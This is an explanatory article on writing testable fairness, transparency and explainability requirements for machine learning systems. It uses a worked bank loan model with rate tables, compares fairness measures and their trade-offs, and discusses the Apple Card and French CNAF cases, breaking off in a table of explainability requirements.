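# Why fairness, transparency and explainability requirements are neglected in machine learning projects, and what that costs later

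## What fairness, transparency and explainability requirements are

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a program derives its rules from recorded examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks use it to score loan applications, and welfare agencies use it to choose which claimants to inspect. A fast and reliable system can still be unfair, opaque or hard to explain. Fairness requirements address whether results differ between groups of people without justification, transparency requirements address whether outsiders can learn the basic facts about the system, and explainability requirements address whether its operators can give reasons for its decisions. A development team can write these requirements in advance, just as it would specify how quickly a web page has to load.

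### Functional and non-functional requirements

A requirement states something a system must do or a property it must have. Software engineers usually distinguish functional requirements, which state what a system must do, from non-functional requirements, which state how well or under what constraints it must do it. *AI-Assisted Requirements Engineering* (2026) gives the example of an online service, where registering a new user is a functional requirement and answering the registration within two seconds is a non-functional one. In a bank's loan system, producing a score for each application is functional. Keeping applicants' records secure is non-functional, and so is giving people who would repay the same chance of a loan whatever group they belong to.

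Non-functional requirements are a broad category. The best known are quality requirements, and *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026) includes performance, safety and security among them. *Classification and Challenges of Non-Functional Requirements in ML-Enabled Systems* (De Martino and Palomba, 2023) reviewed 69 articles and found 30 different non-functional requirements for machine learning alone.

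A non-functional requirement is easy to leave out because the system still runs without it. If the bank's team forgets the requirement to produce a score, the first test fails, but if it forgets to require similar treatment of two groups, the scores still arrive on time and in the right format. Routine monitoring may not raise an alarm either. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) contrasts traditional monitoring, which covers processor load, response time and errors, with the monitoring that a learned system needs, which also covers fairness and the quality of predictions. An applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses sees only the refusal and cannot know how the bank treated everybody else.

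This cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy is also a non-functional requirement and teams seldom forget it. Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2022), in *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, include accuracy in the list they compiled from interviews with practitioners. It counts as non-functional because a loan model that guessed at random would still produce scores. Teams remember accuracy because measuring it is a standard step in building a model, which is not true of fairness, transparency and explainability. Some of the checklists that engineers inherit from ordinary software also leave these three out. For example, *BT-APE* (2026), a paper on sorting requirements automatically, names nine aspects of product quality, including reliability and portability, but none of the three. Some of the ten practitioners whom Habibullah and Horkoff (2021) interviewed for *Non-functional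 Requirements for Machine Learning* did not even know the phrase "non-functional requirement", although they could discuss software qualities once the interviewers showed them examples.

### The stages of a machine learning project

At Microsoft, according to Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2022), in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, teams follow nine steps, which begin with gathering requirements and end with monitoring the model in use. The steps condense into six stages. For a loan system they would run roughly as follows:

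1. **Problem.** The team decides what the model should predict, in this case whether an applicant will repay.
2. **Data.** It collects and cleans records of past loans, marks which borrowers repaid, and chooses the facts about each applicant that the model will use.
3. **Training.** An algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible.
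4. **Evaluation.** The team tries the model on records that it kept out of the training.
5. **Release.** The bank connects the model to its application form, its staff and its letters to customers.
6. **Monitoring.** Staff follow the model's results for as long as it stays in use.

Ordinary software has most of these stages too, but its code alone fixes its behaviour. Alenezi formally describes a learned system by a configuration *c* = (*k*, *d*, *f*, *θ*, *p*, *e*), where *k* is the code, *d* the data, *f* the definitions of the facts drawn from the data, *θ* the trained model, *p* any written prompt (a loan scorer has none) and *e* the computing environment. The observable behaviour *B*(*c*) depends on the whole configuration, not just on *k*. Two banks could therefore run identical code on different loan records and end up with different lending policies, and a reviewer who read only the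 code would see no difference between them.

Passing a test once is also not enough, because loan applicants change, and so do the conditions under which they repay. A configuration that met every requirement at release can fail one a year later even if nobody has changed the code, the data or the model. Engineers call this drift, and it is why a fairness requirement has to cover monitoring as well as testing before release.

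A requirement can apply to different parts of a system, because behaviour has several sources. Habibullah and colleagues distinguish the training data, the learning algorithm, the trained model, the model's results and the wider system that acts on them. For the bank, a requirement on the data might demand enough past borrowers from each group, and a requirement on the model might limit the difference between the groups' approval rates. A requirement on the whole system might cover the letter that a refused applicant receives, or a loan officer's freedom to overrule the score. If loan officers overrule the model mostly in favour of one group, an even-handed model will still produce uneven lending, and testing the model alone will not reveal it. One practitioner whom Habibullah and Horkoff interviewed saw non-functional requirements only for the machine learning component, which would leave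 the letter and the loan officer's decisions without any.

### A loan model in numbers

Suppose that a bank tests its first loan model on 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. The groups differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Suppose also that the bank knows which applicants would repay, 800 in group A and 600 in group B. Real lenders rarely know this, because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

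| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 600 | 1,400 |
| of these, approved | 760 | 480 | 1,240 |
| of these, refused | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Would default | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| of these, approved | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| of these, refused | 140 | 360 | 500 |

Four rates summarise the table. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. The true positive rate is the share of people meeting the criterion who receive the favourable decision, here the share of repayers who are approved. The false positive rate is the share of people not meeting the criterion who receive the favourable decision, here the share of defaulters who are approved. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, here approvals of repayers and refusals of defaulters.

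| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 820 / 1,000 = 82% | 520 / 1,000 = 52% | 1,340 / 2,000 = 67% |
| True positive rate | 760 / 800 = 95% | 480 / 600 = 80% | 1,240 / 1,400 = 88.6% |
| False positive rate | 60 / 200 = 30% | 40 / 400 = 10% | 100 / 600 = 16.7% |
| Accuracy | 900 / 1,000 = 90% | 840 / 1,000 = 84% | 1,740 / 2,000 = 87.0% |

A team that reported only overall accuracy would record 87.0% and miss the difference between the groups. The separate columns show that the model refuses one repayer in twenty in group A and one in five in group B, so a creditworthy person in group B is four times as likely to be refused a loan. The opposite error, lending to people who default, also favours group A, whose defaulters get loans three times as often as group B's.

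The gap in selection rates is 30 percentage points. A perfect model, one that approved every repayer and no defaulter, would still leave a gap of 20 points, because it would approve 80% of group A and 60% of group B. Part of the gap therefore reflects who would repay, and the rest comes from the model's mistakes. The formal definitions of fairness differ on whether the first part is also unfair, and the question cannot be settled by arithmetic.

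### Three qualities that come apart

A fairness requirement is a testable condition on how a system's results may differ between people or groups, such as a limit on the gap between a rate of 95% for one group and 80% for another. Transparency means disclosing that a system is in use, what data and model it relies on, and how its makers tested it. Explainability means being able to give a particular audience reasons for the system's overall behaviour or for a single decision.

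Other sources define these terms differently. Habibullah and colleagues define transparency as the extent to which a user can infer why a system made a particular decision, which is close to explainability as defined above. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, treats transparency as answering what happened, explainability as answering how the system reached a decision, and interpretability as answering why, and what the result means to the user. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) criticizes the field's inconsistent terms, and a note added after publication corrects the paper's own error about which term one widely used scheme treats as the overarching one. A requirement that demands "transparency" without defining it may therefore mean different things to the lawyer who wrote it and the engineer who has to meet it.

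A system can have one of these qualities and lack the others. One example is the Apple Card, a credit card that Goldman Sachs issued with Apple from August 2019. That November an entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit twenty times his wife's, and that a customer service agent could not explain the difference. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated, and its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a statistical analysis of nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It showed that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the department found no violation of fair lending law. The bank had a programme to keep prohibited characteristics out of its model but no comparable plan for customers who wanted to know the basis of their terms. Federal law required it to explain refusals but not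 the size of a credit limit, and customers had to wait six months before they could appeal.

The regulator tested for unlawful discrimination, which is narrower than fairness, and it added that unequal access to credit remains a systemic problem. When the regulator asked, the bank could name the factors behind every complainant's terms, but the customers had not been given those reasons, which is why the definition of explainability has to mention an audience.

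A welfare score in France comes close to the reverse case. CNAF, the national family benefits agency, scores claimants to choose whom to check. According to a text published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the program assigns each variable a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89, adds up the coefficients, and converts the total into a risk score between 0 and 1. Anyone who has the coefficients can say exactly which facts raised a claimant's score, but claimants did not have them. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that the agency refused to disclose the code of the algorithm in use until 15 January 2026.

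La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, is one of 25 organisations that have asked France's highest administrative court to ban the algorithm, so its account is that of a party to the case. It objects that low income, unemployment and disability benefits all raise a person's score, and cites an opinion by the French ombudsperson and an internal CNAF study of 2025. CNAF introduced a new model at the start of 2026 and says it left out the most sensitive or contestable variables. Minutes of the agency's ethics committee, published by CNAF (2025), describe the new model as a logistic regression, which also adds up weighted factors, and call it relatively simple and entirely explainable. The model may well be explainable, but that has no bearing on whether the score is fair.

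The loan model could be transparent without being fair or explainable. The bank could publish both tables above, the origin of its loan records and the type of model it uses, yet have no way to trace a refusal back to its causes through the thousands of small decision rules the model combines. The public would then know a lot about the system, but repayers in group B would still be refused four times as often as repayers in group A, and refused applicants would still not know what to change before applying again. NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily fair, but that fairness is hard to establish in an opaque one. Publishing the tables would not close the gap between the groups, but it would let outsiders see the gap and argue about it.

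Explanations would be a poor substitute for the tables. If the bank found a way to give reasons, it might tell a refused repayer from group B that her credit history was too short. That reason could be accurate, and an applicant from group A might receive the same one. Neither letter would show that the model refuses 120 repayers in one group and 40 in the other, because each letter explains one decision and those counts come from 1,400 people. Explanations can help to uncover direct discrimination, as *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) allows, but they do not address other parts of fairness, such as how a team frames the problem and where it gets its data. The bank's team made both of those choices before there was a model to explain.

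## Writing a fairness requirement that can be tested

A team writing a fairness requirement could start from one that researchers use as a bad example. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical loan system that must ensure that applicants "are treated fairly regardless of their financial background". *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) quotes this requirement and observes that it leaves developers unsure how to measure or enforce fairness.

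"Fairly" might refer to approval rates, wrongful refusals or something else, so two testers could examine the same model and reach opposite verdicts. Read literally, "financial background" forbids the bank to look at income and debts, without which it can hardly lend responsibly. Yet Ramadan and colleagues also note that income, employment history and residence can stand in for protected characteristics, so the phrase covers both facts a lender needs and facts that may let discrimination into its decisions.

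*Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reports Berry's view that a specification for machine learning consists of the measures, their acceptable values and the contextual information that justifies those values. For the bank, this means writing down which groups to compare, the measure, the limit, the data for the check, its date, who is responsible for it, and what happens if the model fails it.

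### Naming the groups

US lenders can take their list of protected attributes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which, according to *Black Loans Matter* (2020), covers attributes such as race, gender, national origin, religion, age, marital status and the receipt of public assistance. Deleting those columns from the data is not enough, because other facts can correlate closely with a protected attribute and act as proxies for it. Ramadan and colleagues recall that in 2016 Amazon's delivery software excluded some African American neighbourhoods from a free service without using customers' ethnicity. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists an applicant's address among the common inputs to loan scoring.

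The team then has to decide how finely to divide people into groups. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) gives an example where men and women receive favourable decisions at equal rates, and so do lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people, yet darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men do worse than lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men. A requirement that compared people by sex and by skin tone separately would miss this. Comparing every combination would reveal it, but each additional attribute with two values doubles the number of groups and leaves fewer people in each.

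Ramadan and colleagues also want the requirement to name the attributes that a system may justifiably use even if the groups fare differently as a result. Buyl and De Bie's discussion of Berkeley's 1973 admissions shows how such attributes can change a comparison between groups. The university accepted 44% of men and 35% of women, but women had applied more often to departments that accepted few people, and most of the departments shown accepted women at a higher rate than men. Similarly, if group B tended to ask the bank for larger loans, taking loan size into account could reverse the result of the comparison.

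### Five measures of fairness

*A Catalog of Fairness-Aware Practices in Machine Learning Engineering* (Voria, Sellitto and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have proposed more than 20 definitions of fairness. Five are enough to show what the bank has to decide. In the formulas below, Ŷ = 1 means the bank approves an applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and G is the applicant's group. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the bank approves someone in group A.

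Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B). The case for it is strongest when the record of past outcomes is suspect. Buyl and De Bie describe a university whose administrators consistently undervalued women. A model that accurately reproduced their decisions would have the same bias, but a requirement of equal admission rates does not rely on past decisions.

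The same measure can give very bad results in lending. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that it rules out even a perfect predictor when the groups differ in how many people repay. If the bank knew who would repay and had to approve 70% of each group, it would refuse 100 repayers in group A and lend to 100 defaulters in group B. They add that a bank can satisfy the measure by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, which may happen by accident when it has little data on one of them.

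Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B). Hardt and colleagues use the example of loans, where people who would repay should have the same chance of borrowing in both groups. This suits a lender whose most harmful mistake is turning away a good customer. However, it places no condition on people who would default, and a bad loan can hurt the borrower too. A lender could meet the requirement by approving 90% of repayers in both groups, while also approving 20% of group A's 200 defaulters and 60% of group B's 400. This would leave 40 people in group A and 240 in group B with debts they cannot pay.

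Equalised odds requires the two groups to have equal approval rates among repayers and also among defaulters: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B) for y = 1 and y = 0. The case for it is strongest where both kinds of error do serious harm, as in criminal justice. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, wrongly rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants.

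Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue against equalised odds in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, on the grounds that error rates differ between groups with different mixtures of risk even when a model estimates everybody's risk correctly. Suppose the bank knows each applicant's true chance of repaying and lends to everyone above 75%. If many of group B's repayers have chances of around 70%, group B will have the lower true positive rate, although the bank treats equal risks equally. To equalise the rates, it would have to accept someone from group B at 70% and perhaps refuse someone from group A at 76%. Corbett-Davies and Goel generally prefer a single cut-off applied to the best available estimate of risk, but accept that a lender may have reasons to set different standards, such as improving the long-run distribution of wealth.

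Predictive parity requires equal precision in both groups. In the loan example, precision is the share of approved people who repay, so the requirement is P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B). If it holds, an investor who buys the bank's loans has no reason to pay less for those made to group B. A related condition, calibration, requires that among people with the same score, the same share repay in each group, at every score level.

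Redlining, the illegal practice of withholding credit from whole neighbourhoods, is the standard example used to argue against relying on such measures. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that a bank could base its scores on neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If both groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy people in neighbourhoods with high default rates. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) considers what applicants must do after a refusal. One applicant might need to raise their income by $200 to gain approval, while an otherwise comparable applicant needs to raise theirs by $400. If one group systematically faces the larger increase, predictive parity will not reveal it.

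Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines it by the condition D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), where d(x, y) is an agreed distance between applicants x and y, M(x) gives x's probabilities of approval and refusal, and D is the distance between two such sets of probabilities. If the agreed distance is 0.1 and one applicant has an 80% chance of approval, the other must have a chance between 70% and 90%. The condition seems right for two applicants with the same income, debts and history but different sexes, and it protects a person whose unfair treatment a group average would hide.

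The difficulty is agreeing on *d*. Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to it one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Buyl and De Bie suggest that the idea is nearly circular, since anyone with an unbiased test of similarity could use it to build the fair classifier directly. A simpler version requires that two people whose data differ only in protected characteristics receive the same decision. A tester can check this by changing the applicant's recorded sex and running the model again. However, any model that never reads the sex column passes, even if it relies on proxies for sex.

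### Why the bank has to choose

The original loan model already comes close to predictive parity. It approves 820 people in group A, of whom 760 repay, and 520 in group B, of whom 480 repay, so its precision is 92.7% for group A and 92.3% for group B. But it refuses repayers in group B four times as often as repayers in group A. The same model would therefore satisfy a team that had chosen predictive parity but fall far short for one that had chosen equal opportunity.

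Suppose the bank now moves its cut-offs, the scores above which it approves a loan, until both groups have a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 20%. The cut-off rises for group A and falls for group B. The adjusted model satisfies equalised odds exactly, and its overall accuracy happens to stay at 87.0%.

| | A, original | B, original | A, adjusted | B, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
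| Repayers approved | 760 of 800 | 480 of 600 | 720 of 800 | 540 of 600 |
| Defaulters approved | 60 of 200 | 40 of 400 | 40 of 200 | 80 of 400 |
| Selection rate | 82% | 52% | 76% | 62% |
| True positive rate | 95% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 92.7% | 92.3% | 94.7% | 87.1% |

The adjustment has opened a gap in precision of more than seven points, and a gap of 14 points in selection rates remains. Better engineering of the cut-offs would not remove either gap, as a short derivation shows. Call the share of a group that would repay its base rate, *p*. In a group of N people, the bank approves N × p × TPR repayers and N × (1 − p) × FPR defaulters, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Dividing the approved defaulters by the approved repayers gives

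(1 − precision) / precision = (1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR),

and solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR.

Chouldechova (2017) published this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* and showed that if two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates must be proportional to p / (1 − p), which is 4 for group A and 1.5 for group B. A precision of 92.5% and a true positive rate of 90% in both groups would therefore force false positive rates of 29.2% for A and 10.9% for B. The false positive rates could be equal only if the base rates were equal or the bank approved no defaulters.

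The identity also explains the dispute over COMPAS. Northpointe, which makes the score, answered ProPublica by pointing out that the score satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended. With base rates that far apart, a score with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal error rates, so both sides had described it correctly.

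Demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, conflicts with equalised odds in a similar way. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, so under equalised odds the two groups' selection rates differ by the difference in their base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR, here 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percentage points. Both requirements can hold only if the base rates are equal or the model approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers, which would make it useless for telling them apart.

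Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores without a cut-off. They required calibration within each group, the same average score for repayers in both groups, and the same average score for defaulters in both groups. If *y* is the average score of repayers and *x* is that of defaulters, calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y). This gives x = 4(1 − y) for group A and x = 1.5(1 − y) for group B. Both equations hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, meaning the score predicts perfectly. Allowing a small tolerance doesn't remove the conflict, because they also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

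Under the identity, the bank can still require both equal precision and equal true positive rates if it accepts unequal false positive rates. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, found that a calibrated model can equalise one kind of error but not both, and that any algorithm which does so is no better than taking an existing model and randomising a share of its predictions. Some loan decisions would in effect be random, which is hard to explain to applicants who are refused.

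Which condition to give up depends on the harms involved. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend an answer, and Buyl and De Bie cite studies in which people disagreed on a definition of fairness and judged a system partly by whether they had personally benefited from it. Equalised odds is a reasonable choice for the loan model, since a wrongful refusal and an unpayable debt both do lasting damage. A team could defend a different choice, but no imperfect model could meet a requirement that included all the measures.

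The choice also affects how the bank may build the model. A cut-off that depends on an applicant's group uses the protected attribute in the decision, and under American law a lender that treats a consumer differently because of such an attribute engages in disparate treatment. A bank in the United States might therefore have to reach the same rates in another way, for example by collecting facts that predict repayment better in group B. Hardt and colleagues, who proposed group-specific cut-offs, say one advantage of their measure is that it encourages lenders to collect better data. They also note that equalising both rates may require some randomised decisions. The example avoids this only because its numbers allow a fixed cut-off for each group to produce the same pair of rates.

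### Setting the limit

The best-known numerical limit comes from American employment practice. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, a group's selection rate is evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The original loan model fails with a ratio of 52 / 82 = 0.63, and the adjusted model passes with a ratio of 62 / 76 = 0.82.

A perfect model would fail this test, because its selection rates of 80% and 60% give a ratio of 0.75. The adjusted model does better than a perfect one because it refuses some of group A's repayers and lends to some of group B's defaulters. The result also depends on which rates are compared. Applying the same 80% threshold to the original model's true positive rates gives 80 / 95 = 0.84, a pass, even though that model refuses one group's repayers four times as often as the other's.

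The four-fifths rule comes from federal hiring guidelines, which never governed lending. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission approved a final rule in December 2026 to rescind them. The statute against job discrimination remains in force. A bank that had written "complies with the four-fifths rule" into its requirement would now be citing a withdrawn document, which is a good reason to write out the number and the formula instead.

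For equalised odds, the team could allow a gap of up to 5 percentage points between the groups' true positive rates. If 600 of every 1,000 applicants from group B would repay, the bank could refuse up to 30 more of those repayers than it would at group A's rate. No formula gives the 5-point limit, so someone with authority over the bank's lending has to decide that 30 extra refusals are acceptable and that the 90 produced by the original 15-point gap are not.

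The team also needs to measure the gap accurately enough to apply the limit. Hardt and colleagues assume the rates are known, but a tester has to estimate them from a sample. If both groups have a true positive rate *r* and the test includes *n* repayers from each, the standard error of the measured gap is √(2r(1 − r) / n). About 95% of measured gaps fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. To measure the gap to within 2.5 points at rates near 90%, the team needs 1.96 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / n) = 0.025, which gives about 1,100 repayers per group. Halving the margin would take four times as many.

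The bank's test set, with 800 repayers in group A and 600 in group B, gives a margin of about 3.2 points at those rates. That is ample for detecting the original gap but not for confirming a repair, because a measured gap of 2 points would be compatible with a true gap of more than 5. Measuring false positive rates takes even more applicants, since defaulters are rarer. At a false positive rate of 20%, a margin of 2.5 points requires almost 2,000 defaulters per group, which means nearly 10,000 applicants in group A. The team might settle for a limit of 10 points on the gap in this rate and a margin of 5, which about 500 defaulters per group would provide.

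A release test should also start from the assumption that the model is unfair. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) proposes a formal test whose starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the model is fair. That suits a regulator who needs evidence before accusing a lender, but it makes a poor release criterion because a small sample rarely provides enough evidence to reject the assumption. With only 100 repayers per group, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so a measured gap of 7 would not count as evidence of unfairness. The bank should instead require the whole 95% interval around the measured gap to lie within the limit, so that a team with too little data fails the check.

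### Finding the data

Measuring a gap between groups requires knowing who belongs to each group, and banks often do not know. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners and found that demographic information was often available only at coarser levels than the individual. Ramadan and colleagues point out that Europe's AI Act obliges companies to audit high-risk systems for bias, while data protection law in most cases prohibits collecting sensitive personal data. Buyl and De Bie note that the Commission's proposal for the AI Act included an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, but they warn that members of disadvantaged groups may have good reasons not to disclose this data.

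One substitute is to estimate group membership. American regulators have published methods that use proxy models to estimate race, according to *Fair lending needs explainable models for responsible recommendation* (2018). Such estimates tend to make gaps look smaller than they are. If one person in ten in each estimated group belongs to the other group, an actual gap of 15 points in true positive rates appears as 12 points.

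Outcomes are harder to obtain than group labels. A real bank would not know which of the 660 applicants refused by the original model would have repaid, because it never lent to them. It therefore could not count the 40 and 120 refused repayers, and without those counts it could not calculate a true positive rate. It could calculate only precision from its own loan book, which looks almost equal across groups for the original model.

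The bank could lend to a random sample of the people it refuses to learn how many would repay. If it sampled one in ten of the 480 people refused in group B, it would make 48 loans, of which about 36 would go bad. If the other 12 were repaid, the bank would estimate that a quarter of the refused were creditworthy, but chance alone could move that share by about 12 points either way. Its estimate of group B's true positive rate would then range from 73% to 89%. The figure of 1,100 repayers assumes known outcomes for everyone in the test, so a bank that has to estimate some outcomes would need at least that many.

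Even complete data may not measure the outcome that matters. Buyl and De Bie give the example of predictive policing, where the data record arrests rather than crimes, so a more heavily policed group appears to commit more crime. Loan repayment can be measured more directly, but it still needs a definition, such as no payment more than 90 days late in the first year.

### The requirement in full

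The remaining entries are the date, the owner and the consequence of failure. Research offers less help with checks after release: of the 135 studies that Voria and colleagues reviewed, 55 dealt with preparing data and only 6 with maintaining a model in use. A one-year definition of repayment also means that the check always looks at lending decisions at least a year old. Selection rates are available at once, so the bank can watch them every month for sudden changes, even though they are not the measure it has chosen. Put together, the vague sentence might become the following:

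| Part | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Groups | Applicants from groups A and B, compared across all loan sizes |
| Measure | True positive rate and false positive rate, where repaying means no payment more than 90 days late in the first year |
| Limit | A gap of at most 5 points in the true positive rate and 10 points in the false positive rate, with the whole 95% interval inside the limit |
| Data | The latest applications with a full year of outcomes, including a random sample of people whom the model would refuse, with at least 1,100 repayers and 500 defaulters per group |
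| Date and owner | Before every release and every six months afterwards; the head of credit risk signs the result |
| Failure | No release; for a model in use, loan officers review every refusal until a corrected model passes |

A tester who had never met the team could apply this requirement and get a definite answer, but that answer would sometimes be wrong. Even with fully known outcomes, a model with no gap would fail one of the requirement's two limits about one time in ten, by chance in the sample. The bank could reduce that risk by testing more people or loosening the limits, and the head of credit risk should know about it before signing.

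### Systems that write text

A loan model makes one decision per applicant, so a tester can count its decisions. A chatbot that answers customers' questions about borrowing has no selection rate, and no recorded outcome shows which answer was correct. Teams working on chatbots, web search and tutoring software told Holstein and colleagues that the usual metrics did not fit their products, so they needed ways to audit the whole system for fairness. Such products can still be unfair, as in the tests Voria and colleagues cite, where AI assistants made biased assumptions about gender.

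One solution is to choose an event and measure its rate. The bank could write 1,100 questions and send each in two versions that differ only in the customer's stated sex, then count how often the chatbot suggests a smaller loan or omits the right to appeal. This applies the simple version of individual fairness, and because the bank invents the customers, it needs no sensitive data and can make the sample as large as it likes. Since a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, the team would also have to repeat identical questions to measure the normal variation. The method detects only the events the team chose to count, and invented customers may not write as real ones do.

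Another approach is to identify where unfairness could enter a process before trying to measure it. Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) adapted a safety engineering technique for this in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*. People who know the process work with bias specialists to map its steps, identify what could go wrong at each step, rate the impact and likelihood of each hazard, and write requirements that change the process. The researchers applied the technique to recruitment at a machinery company and a public university, and found hazards in up to 27% of the process elements. Staff considered most of the proposed remedies appropriate, including independent review and collective decisions, but noted that local conditions might hinder them. The evidence comes from two organisations and the opinions of their staff, and it does not establish that recruitment became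 fairer. For the chatbot, such an analysis might produce a requirement that a loan officer read the original conversation before acting on the chatbot's summary of it. An auditor could check whether officers do so, but that would not show whether customers from both groups received equally good advice.

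## Writing transparency and explainability requirements that can be tested

"Loan decisions must be explainable" is hard to test because it doesn't specify who should receive the explanation, what it should cover, or how to tell whether it worked. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fault in a requirement for a mathematics app, drafted with the help of a language model. The requirement called for explanations that would make the app's interface "easier to understand", but didn't specify which parts were confusing, when to explain them or how to verify the result. Developers rated it the least useful for implementation of all the drafts written with the model's help. The paper proposes a guideline for writing such requirements, which is to state the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome, with measurable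 criteria.

### Explainable to whom, and about what

*Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) defines explainability relative to an audience. As *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) restates the definition, a system is explainable if some means M can produce an explanation of a matter X, with respect to an aspect Y, for a target group G in a context C. M can be the system itself, a manual or a member of staff. Information counts as an explanation only if any representative member of G who processes it in C comes to understand that aspect of X. By this definition, the Apple Card's credit limits were explainable to the regulator but not to the customers.

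*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019), which gives an earlier version of the definition, uses the example of a car's navigation system that leaves the freeway because of an accident ahead. An engineer can understand the detour from the log of traffic messages, but a driver needs a symbol on the map. The paper also distinguishes understanding from the feeling of having understood, so a survey that asks applicants whether they found a letter clear does not test explainability.

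For the loan system, the definition can be filled in as follows:

| Audience | Aspect to explain | Context | What would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Why the bank refused this application, and what would change the result | At home, without training, with a deadline for appeal | The few facts that decided the case, with the values the bank used |
| Loan officer | Whether the score fits this applicant or deserves overruling | At a desk, with a few minutes per case | Past customers with similar profiles, and whether they repaid |
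| Auditor | Whether the stated reasons were the model's reasons, in both groups | Months or years later, without the team's help | Stored records and the means to rerun the model |
| Developer | Which facts or records led the model to a wrong score | During testing, with full access | Simple rules that approximate the model, and each fact's contribution to a score |

The comparison with past customers comes from *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents a toolkit of explanation methods. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) describes a similar division, in which data scientists get rules, loan officers get typical cases, and customers get the factors that would change their result.

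None of these explanations can replace the others. *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019) considers telling applicants that they were refused because their profile resembled that of another refused applicant. This may help a scientist validate the model, but it gives the applicant nothing to act on, and with enough detail to be useful it would expose another customer's finances. The developer's list of contributions would overwhelm most applicants. The applicant's letter covers one case, so an auditor could not use it to compare the groups. In the loan application workshops that *Stakeholder-in-the-Loop Fair Decisions* (2023) describes, only the data scientists needed information on sensitive attributes, while the loan officers needed a way to report "questionable" attributes that the model should not use.

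### One requirement for each audience

The bank could write these requirements. As with the fairness limits, somebody with authority over lending has to choose the numbers.

| Audience | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Each refusal letter lists up to four facts, the values the bank used and a target for each; meeting all the targets would have led to approval | Rerun 300 refused applications with the targets filled in; the model approves at least 285 |
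| Refused applicant | A reader can find an error worth disputing | Give 50 trial readers a letter with one wrong figure, together with the correct documents; at least 40 find it within ten minutes |
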